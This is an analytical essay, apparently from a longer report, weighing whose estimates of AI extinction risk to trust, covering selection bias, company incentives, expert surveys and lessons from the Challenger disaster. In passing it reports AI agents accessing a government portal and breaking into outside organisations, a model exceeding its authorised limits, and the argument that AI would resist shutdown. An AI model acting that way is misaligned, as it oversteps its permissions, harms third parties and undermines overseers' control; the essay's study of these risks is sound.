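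Collins and Evans think that critics may be better judges of art than artists are, because people make art for others to experience. In science, they give more weight to those who do the work. But they argue that scientists outside their own specialism "have nothing special to offer" and should count as ordinary citizens. They also think that someone with long practical experience and no certificate can be a real expert.

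A professor who has published on medical imaging for twenty years is an authority on that subject, but may know less about how the largest language models behave than a 26-year-old engineer who trains them and has never published a paper. AI Impacts would invite the professor to its survey but not the engineer. But nobody, including the engineer, has contributory expertise in AI catastrophes, because there hasn't been one. Training a model gives no practice in judging whether governments would notice a disaster in time or whether societies would recover from it.

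It therefore makes sense to split the question into parts and ask who has worked on each.

| Part of the question | Who knows it most directly | What they can't learn from that work |
|---|---|---|
| What can the next model do? | Lab staff who train and test it | What people will do with it |
| When will a lab release it, and with what safeguards? | Lab leaders | How rivals and governments will respond |
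| Do present methods of controlling AI work? | Alignment researchers in labs and universities | Whether the methods will work on far more capable systems |
| Could an AI-designed virus or a large cyberattack succeed? | Biologists and security engineers | How capable future AI will be |
| Would people regain control after a disaster? | Emergency planners and historians of past disasters | How an AI system would act against them |

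Estimating the probability of extinction draws on all five rows, and no one in either group has worked on all of them. Anyone who gives a single figure is therefore speaking partly as a layperson, though that doesn't make all estimates equally good.

Collins and Evans also warn that scientists at the centre of a dispute keep hearing counterarguments and stay uncertain for longer, while colleagues just outside it get a simplified version and become surer. If AI research works the same way, a confident tone from someone a step away from the work is no reason to believe them. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said he was "honestly not sure", which is roughly what the two sociologists would predict from an insider. But Jacob Coxon was also an insider, and he sounded sure.

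### What builders see before anyone else

The best reason to defer to builders is that a dangerous ability will probably exist inside a company before anyone outside hears of it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, distinguish when an AI system first has an ability from when that ability comes into wide use. (Language models did most of the drafting of this report for the research organisation RAND, and researchers directed, checked and revised it.) In between, lab staff can try a model nobody else has seen, see the results of training runs and read internal accounts of what went wrong. Lab leaders also know how much computing power they have ordered and what they plan to do with it, while outsiders have to forecast those decisions.

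This advantage would be largest if AI began to speed up its own development. Sarma and colleagues describe a scenario in which progress accelerates inside the labs while the outside economy hardly changes, leaving outsiders little warning. They point out that the labs hold the most informative data on how much AI contributes to AI research, such as internal productivity figures and records of code changes. If that data suggested an explosion in AI progress, a survey of 1,580 people who had never seen it would offer little reassurance.

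Only a lab can supply evidence like Anthropic's measure of how much of its research is led by its AI model, Claude. It also concerns what may be the most important trend to follow, since Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink their longer timelines if AI comes to automate more than half of AI research.

The share of research that AI leads depends heavily on how the lab counts it. If AI leads 60 projects that take a week each and people lead 40 that take six weeks each, AI leads 60% of the projects but only 20% of the work by time. Even an agreed measure wouldn't show how fast research is progressing because, as Sarma and colleagues note, a lab may need more automation just to keep up its present pace as the research gets harder.

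People's impressions of their own work can mislead them too. Sarma and colleagues cite a trial by the evaluation group METR in which experienced open-source programmers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. The programmers believed the tools had made them 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. The tools dated from early 2025, and newer ones may well save time. The trial is still a reason to trust a lab's measurements over its employees' sense that everything is speeding up, and to trust measurements that outsiders can check over both.

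The second case reflects less well on the builders. In 2026 OpenAI was slow to discover that one of its agents had gained access to an Australian government portal, and slow to disclose it. The delay in disclosure supports deferring to builders, because for a time some people at OpenAI knew something relevant to AI risk that the public did not. But before the discovery, OpenAI's staff did not know about the incident either, even though the agent was theirs, and this counts against deference. Builders see internal incidents first only if they are looking for them, and an employee who says that nothing alarming has happened may not have heard about an incident yet.

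### How long the head start lasts

Much of what lab staff know about a model's abilities becomes public when the lab releases the model. Labs usually publish a major model with a system card, which describes the tests they ran and the risks they found. Outsiders can then test the model themselves, which is worth doing because Sarma and colleagues report that independent testers often get substantially lower scores than developers do.

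How much lab staff learn from seeing models early depends on how quickly the models improve. METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by how long a skilled person would take. According to Sarma and colleagues, that length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and the pace may have picked up since. At the seven-month rate, a model that lab staff see six months before the public does can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best public model can. If the length doubles every four months, the figure is 2.8 times.

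A six-month head start is a big advantage for anyone preparing for next year's cyberattacks, but it is far too small to explain why Dario Amodei's date for very capable AI came at least fifteen years before the researchers' even-odds year. A researcher who waited six months would have seen roughly what he had seen, and most would presumably still have disagreed with him about what it meant. The exception is an intelligence explosion. If years of progress took place in a few months, insiders could see all of it before outsiders learned of it.

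System cards leave out some of what insiders know. A company may withhold a model, as OpenAI did with a more powerful one in September 2026, and its plans and its researchers' productivity are commercial secrets. Builders therefore have a lasting advantage in knowing what the labs are about to do, but their advantage in knowing what released models can do is brief.

### Better information and better judgement

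Even perfect knowledge of the next model covers only part of the path to disaster. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that AI far beyond human ability arrives within twenty years, a 20% chance that people would then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that they would never get control back. The chance of a permanent loss of control is:

50% × 20% × 50% = 5%

Suppose a lab shows the outsider unreleased results so impressive that the first figure rises to 95%, which brings the total to 9.5%. Inside information about capabilities has nearly doubled the estimate, but it can't raise it much further. To reach the coin toss that Geoffrey Irving describes, the outsider would also have to believe that people would probably lose control and would probably not recover. Internal incidents provide some evidence about losing control but very little about recovery.

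Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. If the labs' private evidence were decisive, people who had seen it would tend to agree. An outsider who deferred to insiders would still have to choose which ones to believe.

Experience in AI doesn't bring skill at forecasting either. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI researchers know the subject but haven't trained as forecasters, while the best general forecasters lack expertise in AI. They see no empirical basis for deciding whether subject knowledge or forecasting skill matters more for questions about human-level AI. The point applies equally to a lab's chief scientist and to a professor with 10,000 citations, because judging social catastrophe is a different skill from building AI systems or publishing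 papers about them.

### Severin Field's survey of 111 experts

Researchers may know a lot about machine learning and still not have looked closely at the arguments for catastrophe. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey with 111 responses. Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS. He added about 100 doctoral students and about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that also supported his study.

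Field asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements, and the answers fell into two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" outlook tended to think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn it off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. They also wanted artificial general intelligence sooner. People with the "uncontrollable agent" outlook expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted more caution.

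There was more common ground than the two labels suggest. Field found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. Some respondents must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent because a risk can deserve concern and still be smaller than people generally claim.

He also asked how well people knew four ideas from AI safety research.

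| Idea | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI as it becomes more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different aims tend to seek the same means, such as survival | 21% | 63% |
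| Coherent extrapolated volition | Designing AI to pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had "heard of" instrumental convergence. That sentence is a poor one to quote, because the 21% are those who claimed to know the idea at least fairly well, and some of the other 79% had certainly heard of it.

The idea matters because it underlies a common argument for expecting danger. An AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being turned off, since it couldn't achieve the goal if it were off. Someone who has never met this argument may well assume that only a malicious machine would resist being turned off. But people can know an idea without knowing its name, and 51% of Field's respondents agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI. Some respondents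 were also unfamiliar with technical terms from machine learning. About four in ten had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic principle of how models learn from data.

Field concludes that unfamiliarity with these ideas was strongly associated with lower concern, and suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but the evidence is weaker than this implies. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. More strikingly, 15% of those who knew scalable oversight thought people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the first group had at most about 25 members, so the 15% represents about four people.

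The survey also cannot separate cause from effect. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or people who are already worried may seek them out. Field tried to find out by giving each respondent a short text, chosen at random. Three of the texts warned about the dangers of technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed. This counts against the view that sceptics only need to hear the case, though perhaps not by much, because reading a text for under five minutes is a poor substitute for studying a subject.

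The other weakness is the sample. Field reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry and 9.3% were safety researchers. Those percentages fit a total of 86 people rather than 111, which would make 57 academics, 14 people in industry and 8 safety researchers. Fourteen people are too few to support conclusions about an industry, and Field warns that people already interested in safety may have been more willing to reply.

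His survey gives some support to the claim that many published researchers who estimate the risk of extinction haven't studied the main arguments about it. That doesn't mean they would give higher figures if they had, and knowing the vocabulary of AI safety doesn't prove that the theory is right. The most worried respondents, meanwhile, knew slightly less about machine learning than the others did.

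### Specialists in AI risk as a third group

If researchers haven't studied the arguments and builders have studied mainly their own systems, people who work full-time on AI risk look like the obvious alternative. Goldman distinguishes two senses of expertise. An expert in the strong sense has true answers to a field's main questions, while an expert in the weak sense knows the evidence, the arguments and who disagrees with whom, even if the expert's answers are wrong. Nobody can show that risk specialists are experts in the strong sense, since the main question is still open, but many of them are clearly experts in the weak sense.

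*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is the largest recent attempt to collect risk estimates from a panel of AI experts. Its 272 participants answered in three rounds in late 2025. In each round, they gave ratings and reasons, read other participants' anonymized reasons and could change their answers. This procedure, called the Delphi method, suits Goldman's test of agreement fairly well. The participants influenced one another, but through reasons rather than reputation, and a person's agreement counts for more if they have weighed a colleague's reasons and accepted them than if they have copied the answer.

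The panel gave AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, an average 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. The study's threshold for a catastrophe is far below extinction, so this figure isn't comparable with the researchers' 10%. Oddly, even with practical precautions in place, participants gave each of 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe. This may be because they had to spread their probability over five levels of severity and left a little in the top level whatever the risk. The study's team describe the figures as a summary of expert belief, not measured frequencies.

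The main objection to specialists is that they chose the subject because it worried them. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 young researchers think AI could be catastrophic, and 20% of those go into safety research, compared with 1% of the other 800. The field gains 40 worried people and 8 unworried ones, so more than four-fifths of its specialists would be worried before learning anything on the job. In Field's survey, safety researchers disagreed far more than academics did with the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks, scoring 1.57 against 3.27 on a scale where 5 is strong agreement. One would expect that gap whether study had taught them that the danger is real or they had thought so from the start.

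This kind of selection happens in other fields too. People who fear epidemics are probably more likely to become epidemiologists, but governments still consult them because anyone can check their claims against past epidemics. AI risk has no comparable past cases. A survey could separate learning from selection by questioning people when they enter the field and again five years later, or by comparing people who joined out of worry with people who joined out of interest in the mathematics.

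Until someone does that, the specialists' probabilities shouldn't be used to settle disagreements between researchers and builders. The specialists' knowledge of the arguments is more useful. A minister who has heard that people can always turn an AI system off should ask a safety researcher for the best reply, ask a sceptic for the best answer to it, and notice whether either avoids the point.

### Whether anyone can know the number

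Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that a government should act on a probability only if it has a basis that doubters can inspect. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes among similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike by calculating orbits. For extinction caused by AI, there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so a percentage from any of the three groups is a personal judgement rather than a measurement.

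Their objection doesn't rule out every forecast about AI. Sarma and colleagues cite them for the argument that economies take decades to absorb a major new technology, which rests partly on cases such as the electrification of American factories. People who disagree about whether AI resembles electricity can discuss that historical evidence, but two people who put the chance of extinction at 2% and 40% may have nothing to compare except how they feel about the arguments.

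Grace replies with her general defence of the survey for AI Impacts, which is that governments already guess how large a technology's benefits and harms will be when they decide whether to rush it or regulate it carefully. She agrees that a trustworthy quantitative model would be better, and says that the right response to the survey is often urgent, more thorough analysis rather than action on the exact numbers. This concedes a good deal to Narayanan and Kapoor, but leaves in dispute whether a rough number from researchers is better than none.

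A simple case helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would cut the risk of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth. It pays for itself if the risk is above 1%:

1% × $1 trillion × one tenth = $1 billion

Grace is right that a minister deciding on this measure has to judge whether the risk is above 1%, though not whether it is 5% or 10%. Rejecting the measure because nobody knows the probability has the same effect as deciding that the risk is below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor can still ask why researchers' guesses should be better than the minister's. The most plausible answer is that researchers know more about some parts of the problem, such as how reliable present systems are, and no more than anyone else about the rest.

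Sarma and colleagues propose a way to plan without first agreeing on a probability. Defence ministries prepare for a war over Taiwan because it is plausible and would be terrible, without waiting for analysts to agree on how likely it is. Governments could prepare for very capable AI the same way. Even this approach needs a rough judgement of likelihood, because no ministry can prepare for everything that somebody finds plausible.

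## Allow for selection and incentives in both groups

Nearly everyone with inside knowledge of a frontier lab chose to work there, and nearly everyone who receives the AI Impacts survey chose a career in AI. Certain kinds of people are more likely to make those choices, so both groups' opinions were skewed before they learned anything on the job. After that, they gain money and reputation for some opinions and lose them for others. Opinions shaped in this way can still be true, but they are weaker evidence.

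### Founders who worried before they began

The three best-known labs began with people who already thought very powerful AI was possible and dangerous. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, ended his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, by warning about the power such machines could have. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and helped found OpenAI that December. OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it was concerned about a race late in AI development that would leave no time for safety precautions. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company says its founders thought AI might matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, perhaps within a decade, and weren't confident it would go well.

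For these founders, believing AI was dangerous was almost a precondition for starting a lab. Suppose that in 2010 one technologist in a hundred feared superintelligence, mostly because of temperament and reading, and that only those people cared enough to start a lab devoted to it. The founders of every such lab would then agree that AI is dangerous, whether or not it is. Goldman's ratio would be 1, so their agreement would add no evidence.

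Meta is a rough comparison, having set up an ordinary corporate research lab in 2013 and hired Yann LeCun to run it. He did not change his mind about extinction during his years there. One company is weak evidence, and Meta's present chief scientist does sound worried about the pace of progress. Still, the leaders of these four labs have mostly kept the views on extinction they started with.

Selection can't so easily explain a change of mind. Geoffrey Hinton worked on neural networks for decades for reasons unrelated to AI risk, and said in 2023 that he no longer believed machines were 30 to 50 years from overtaking people. It therefore helps to know when and why a builder began to worry. An engineer who joined a lab for the salary and became frightened three years later may have learned something there, whereas the fear a founder has had since 2008 is little evidence of what happened inside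 the lab afterwards.

### Why forecasts lean early

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applies similar reasoning to forecast dates. People who expect fast progress are more likely to enter AI research, and those who expect human-level machines soon are more likely to specialise in artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a collection of past predictions, the median AGI specialist expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. AI researchers seemed to expect it sooner than people outside the field, though that comparison is based on few people.

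Specialists might expect earlier dates because they know more, and AI Impacts concedes that its data can't rule this out. It therefore treats the gaps between groups as the most that selection could explain. It also points out that sorting people into groups causes error only when some groups speak more often than others, and here the groups that expect early dates made most of the statements. Of the collection's 41 statements since 2000, 29 came from researchers in AI or general intelligence.

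People who expect AI early also have more to say about it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and the others will leave it out, so someone who collects predictions from the books will find only early ones. Builders' forecasts go through much the same selection before they reach the public, while answers to the AI Impacts survey mostly don't.

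Both groups' dates are therefore probably biased early, the builders' more than the researchers'. But adding twenty years to Dario Amodei's forecast of 2026 or 2027 would overcorrect, because it would put his date a few years after the researchers' even-odds year of 2042 and assume that he knows nothing they don't.

The direction of the bias in risk estimates is less clear. Someone who chose AI research for its promise may be slow to believe it could be deadly. Published researchers and the founders of the three labs may therefore both lean towards early dates, with the researchers leaning towards low risk and the founders towards high risk.

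### Those who stay away and those who leave

People who find the risk intolerable mostly don't apply to frontier labs, and some who do join resign later. Down To Earth lists several people who left, including Mrinank Sharma, a safety lead at Anthropic, and predicts that the labs will replace staff who quit over safety.

If the most worried staff are more likely to resign, a lab's staff can appear less worried on average even when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, of whom 600 put the chance of extinction at 2%, 300 at 15% and 100 at 50%. The average is 10.7%. Half of the most worried group then resign, and the lab replaces them with 50 people who say 2%. The average falls to 8.3%, and anyone who surveyed the lab before and after could mistake the drop for evidence that the risk had fallen.

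Not every departure is like this. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind because he objected to military use, specifically what Down To Earth calls "killer drones". Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and went on to build the same kind of system.

Plenty of worried people also stay. According to Down To Earth, the companies carry on because they believe that the benefits outweigh the risk, that nobody can make dangerous AI safe without building it, and that a rival will build it anyway. An employee who accepts the last of these reasons could put the chance of extinction at 50% and still stay, because resigning wouldn't lower it. Staying does suggest that employees believe their presence helps, or at least does no harm, and well-paid people have an obvious motive to believe that.

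Selection removes people at both extremes of opinion about how dangerous AI is, since those who see no danger have little reason to join a safety team and the most frightened tend to leave. But it removes mainly one side of the debate over whether frontier labs should exist, the people who think they shouldn't. A lab employee's view that building these systems is justified therefore deserves a heavier discount than the same employee's view of the risk.

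### How each claim affects a company

Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasts about AI influence what they predict, because optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and make regulation seem more urgent. When a lab leader makes such a forecast, it also affects the lab's business. The effects depend on the claim, and the table gives a judgement of each claim's effects for a company raising money and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic is in that position. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* reports that it filed confidential draft papers with the US regulator in June 2026.

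| Claim | Funding | Recruitment | Regulation | Liability | Share offering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI will soon be powerful" | Helps a lot | Helps | Mixed: invites rules but also government support | Hurts slightly: harm becomes easier to foresee | Helps, unless the company exaggerates |
| "AI may kill everyone" | Mixed: implies great power but alarms cautious investors | Helps with people who care about safety, hurts with others | Hurts, unless the rules burden rivals more | Hurts: shows that the company knew of the danger | Hurts the price but protects against a charge of concealment |
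| "Our AI is safe" | Helps | Helps with most applicants | Helps: weakens the case for new rules | Hurts badly if untrue | Helps, but invites lawsuits if untrue |
| "Slow everyone down" | Hurts: delays returns | Helps with worried staff | Helps a leading company if the rules protect its lead | Little effect | Hurts: lowers expected growth |

The claim that AI will soon be powerful is the most profitable one for builders to make, and it is also where they differ most from published researchers. Incentives also affect some of the evidence for it. Sarma and colleagues note that much of what outsiders know about AI speeding up AI research comes from lab researchers, who have an incentive to emphasise it. This is a reason to discount Amodei's date for powerful AI more than his 25% risk estimate.

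Financial incentives can push a lab toward or away from caution about extinction risk. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst warns that safety problems can hurt investors through lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower launches and lost trust among business customers. But according to Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*, stock analysts could consider the company "slow and too safe" if OpenAI released something better. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors could also value the stock less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity.

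Incentives also vary within a company. Unlike a salesperson's bonus, a safety researcher's budget depends on colleagues taking the danger seriously. But if both own shares, both lose money when a warning frightens buyers away.

### The marketing and capture charges

Some critics think the warnings serve business interests. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. The same month, LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of lobbying for rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. This is a charge of regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. Other critics say the warnings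 are marketing, because calling a product dangerous enough to end the world makes it sound powerful and therefore worth buying.

Both accusers also had commercial interests. LeCun's employer was giving its models away, and strict rules on open models would have hurt it. Ng invests in AI start-ups. A commercial interest is as much a reason to dismiss a denial of AI risk as to dismiss a warning.

Legg and Altman wrote about the danger of AI before they had a product to sell, which weakens the charge that founders' warnings are marketing. Marketing may explain why a company repeats a warning so often, but it is a poor explanation of why the founders came to believe it. A critic who says that these founders started labs because they already feared AI has also conceded that the fear is sincere, so it is hard for that critic to dismiss the same fear as marketing.

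Companies' responses to actual bills test the charge that large AI companies support regulation to burden smaller rivals. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Few small firms could have spent that much, so the bill would have done little to burden them. OpenAI opposed it, and Anthropic gave it guarded support after amendments. Ng and LeCun also opposed it, partly because they thought it would harm open-source AI, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI's opposition is evidence against the idea that it welcomes any rule it can afford to follow, though it may have hoped for a national law that it could do more to shape.

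A call to slow down can also benefit a company that is behind. In March 2023, Elon Musk signed the pause letter and incorporated xAI. A pause by the leaders would have helped a company starting from nothing, though he had already been warning about AI for years.

The usual reply to both charges is that insiders give something up by speaking out. Hinton told Ng that he had left Google so that he could talk freely about the threat. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later let him keep them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before his shares there had vested, according to NDTV. Public warnings also bring rewards, such as an audience and offers of work from campaign groups, but few people would expect those to match a stake in a frontier lab.

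The reply works less well for chief executives, who can warn about extinction while their companies grow. Giving up a fortune over the issue would be stronger evidence of belief than a warning. Suppose 80% of leaders who believe AI could kill everyone would say so in an interview, and 40% of those who don't believe it would say so anyway because it sounds responsible. Hearing the statement then doubles the odds that the speaker believes it. If 10% of believers but only 1% of non-believers would give up a fortune over the issue, seeing a leader do so multiplies the odds by ten.

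On the same numbers, not making the sacrifice is only weak evidence of disbelief. Ninety per cent of believers would keep the money, and so would 99% of non-believers, so the odds that someone is a believer fall by only about a tenth when they keep it. Critics who ask why lab staff don't all resign if they are so frightened are relying on this weak evidence.

### What the companies gave up in 2026

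Readers can judge companies' actions the same way, by asking what a company gave up by acting and whether a company that dismissed the risk of extinction would have done the same thing.

Anthropic's clearest promise of restraint was a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company is most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the new policy frees Anthropic from its promise when it would matter most. After Coxon resigned, Anthropic cited the same policy in its defence, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

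Dropping the pledge is weak evidence about whether Anthropic's leaders believe in the danger. Leaders who believe in it could still drop the pledge if they think a rival would simply carry on, because a pause by one company would then set that company back a lot and prevent little. Leaders who never believed in it would also have dropped the pledge. The decision does show that readers should give little weight to a company's promise about its future conduct if the company can rewrite the promise by itself.

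OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work that summer. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in August in the training that prepares its latest models for release. By its own account in *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

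These pauses set both companies back in a race where months matter. But any company whose product had just broken into other firms' computers would want to prevent a repeat, if only to avoid lawsuits. The pauses are decent evidence that both companies take loss of control seriously as a practical problem, but weak evidence about extinction.

OpenAI went further in September. The Associated Press reported that it had paused training of its latest models until it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. An open-ended pause and a cancelled launch cost more than a two-week delay, and they count against the view that the company's caution is only talk. But a company could also have commercial reasons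 to hold back a model that exceeds its authority, since such a model is a defective product.

It would be stronger evidence if a company gave up its place in the race without an accident or embarrassment forcing it to, and its rivals didn't do the same. None of the 2026 pauses meets all three conditions. They show that OpenAI and Anthropic will slow down somewhat after an incident, but not what either would sacrifice because of an argument.

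### Warnings to investors

The State of AI argues that a share offering changes the meaning of Anthropic's warnings. For five years, talk of extinction did the company little harm and set it apart from its competitors, but managers can be held legally liable for what they write in a prospectus. On this view, the existential warning reported for Anthropic's prospectus is more credible than the same words in an interview.

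That is half right, because liability does discourage a company from writing things it knows to be false. But investors who lose money usually sue over a risk the company left out, so lawyers have a strong reason to include one more. Once a chief executive has publicly put a number on the danger, the lawyers can hardly omit it. The warning will also appear alongside more ordinary business risks. Gizmodo, citing CNBC's unnamed sources, reports that the prospectus will treat public hostility to AI and data centres as a key risk.

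(The risk factors in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* are the journalists' own mock-up and shouldn't be quoted as Anthropic's.)

Terms that cost investors money would be more useful evidence. If Anthropic told share buyers that it might withhold its best model for a year, and explained who could decide this and on what grounds, it would be accepting a lower share price for the sake of caution.

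### Incentives in universities

Academics compete for grants, students and attention, and their interests in this debate depend on their speciality. A researcher who studies biased hiring software competes for headlines and money with those who study extinction risk, and so has a reason to think that risk a distraction. One who runs a safety group benefits when people are afraid. Interests like these partly cancel out in a survey of more than a thousand people, but they can't among half a dozen lab leaders who are all in the same business.

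Some interests are more widely shared. Universities can't afford to train the largest models, so most academics work on something else. Sarma and colleagues describe some forecasters who think small improvements to present methods will produce human-level AI by the early 2030s at the latest, and others who think it will require new ideas and arrive between the mid-2030s and the 2050s or later. A professor working on new ideas would like them to be necessary, just as a company that has spent billions on present methods would like those to be enough. These interests may explain some of the gap between the predicted dates, but they give no reason to trust either side more.

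Academics also dislike hype. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012), who studied climate science, describe restraint as a norm among scientists that leads many of them to be cautious and to understate rather than overstate. An AI professor who announces a 30% chance of extinction at a conference may damage their reputation. The survey is anonymous, which removes the fear of looking foolish in front of colleagues, but people may apply the same restraint to their private beliefs.

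It doesn't follow that the researchers' 10% is an underestimate. Climate scientists had measurements and physical models, so a critic could compare their cautious statements with the evidence. An AI researcher without such data might show restraint by declining to give a number.

Industry money may matter more. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Abdalla and Abdalla looked at computer science departments at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of the academics whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. Academics sometimes don't know who is funding their work. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard problems for testing AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned of this only when OpenAI announced its new model's results.

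Money from these companies could make academics too impressed by AI or too ready to play down its dangers. If this had a large effect on risk estimates, company employees, who depend entirely on the industry, would probably answer differently from academics. The two groups' medians matched in the 2023 survey, which is somewhat reassuring, though many of the academics may have hoped to work at a frontier lab.

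### MacKenzie's certainty trough

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that it is an oversimplification to expect the people who know a technology best to trust it most. MacKenzie's best-known example is the accuracy of American nuclear missiles. People closely involved in producing the accuracy figures knew how much guesswork they contained and had doubts. People who relied on the missiles and were committed to them had fewer doubts, and supporters of a rival weapon, the bomber, had the most. The trough is the dip in uncertainty among people at a middle distance from the work.

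In AI, the engineers who train and test models would be at the near end of the graph. Executives, investors and business customers would be in the trough, and critics with no stake in the product would be at the far end. If the pattern holds, the people most confident that a model is safe will be those who sell it or depend on it. The July staff letter fits this pattern, though Amodei and other senior people also signed it.

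Lahsen's study of climate modellers gives two good reasons not to rely on the idea too heavily. She interviewed and observed modellers, and found it hard to separate the models' producers from their users because many scientists were both and the work took place at several sites. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting their own models' shortcomings. Both points apply to AI, since lab engineers use their models all day to write code, no single team understands a whole model, and outside testers can find faults that its makers have missed.

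MacKenzie's certainty trough also describes confidence that a technology does what its promoters claim. An engineer who doubts the claim "our AI is safe" may put the chance of extinction anywhere from 1% to 50%. Readers can use the trough to help decide whose reassurance to question, but not to estimate the probability of extinction.

### Feynman and the shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman found a far larger gap between managers and engineers while serving on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. He noted that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

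Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and 0.025% if it is 1 in 100,000. By the time the shuttles retired, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions, according to Big Think, or about 1 in 68.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep the money coming, or they may have believed the figure, which would mean they and their engineers were hardly communicating. He didn't choose between these explanations, and a reader of a lab's safety claims often can't either. The figure is wrong under both, so a lab leader's sincerity doesn't show that the leader is right.

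The story is less tidy than managers against engineers. For the main engines alone, Feynman gives these estimates of the chance of failure:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

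The manufacturer's engineers held views much closer to the managers' than to the independent adviser's. They were optimistic about their own product despite their technical knowledge, which is a reason to want outside testers as well as candid staff.

Even the worried engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett report a later analysis that used everything NASA had learned from both accidents and put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. They also list two estimates from the early 1980s. One firm relied on engineering judgement and estimated between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later, another firm made more use of past data and estimated about 1 in 35. Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI resemble the first firm's because they depend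 on judgement.

Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, and the successful flights made matters worse because officials took each safe return as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. When the erosion reached a third of the level at which a seal had failed in a test, they called this a safety factor of three, although the designers had never meant the seals to erode at all. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, finds that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and that it fell substantially only after major events such as the two accidents.

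This matters for OpenAI's plan to release each model, learn from its problems and improve the next. The method works for faults that appear in time and do limited damage. A run of releases without a disaster is poor evidence about a fault that hasn't yet appeared, and people couldn't learn from human extinction.

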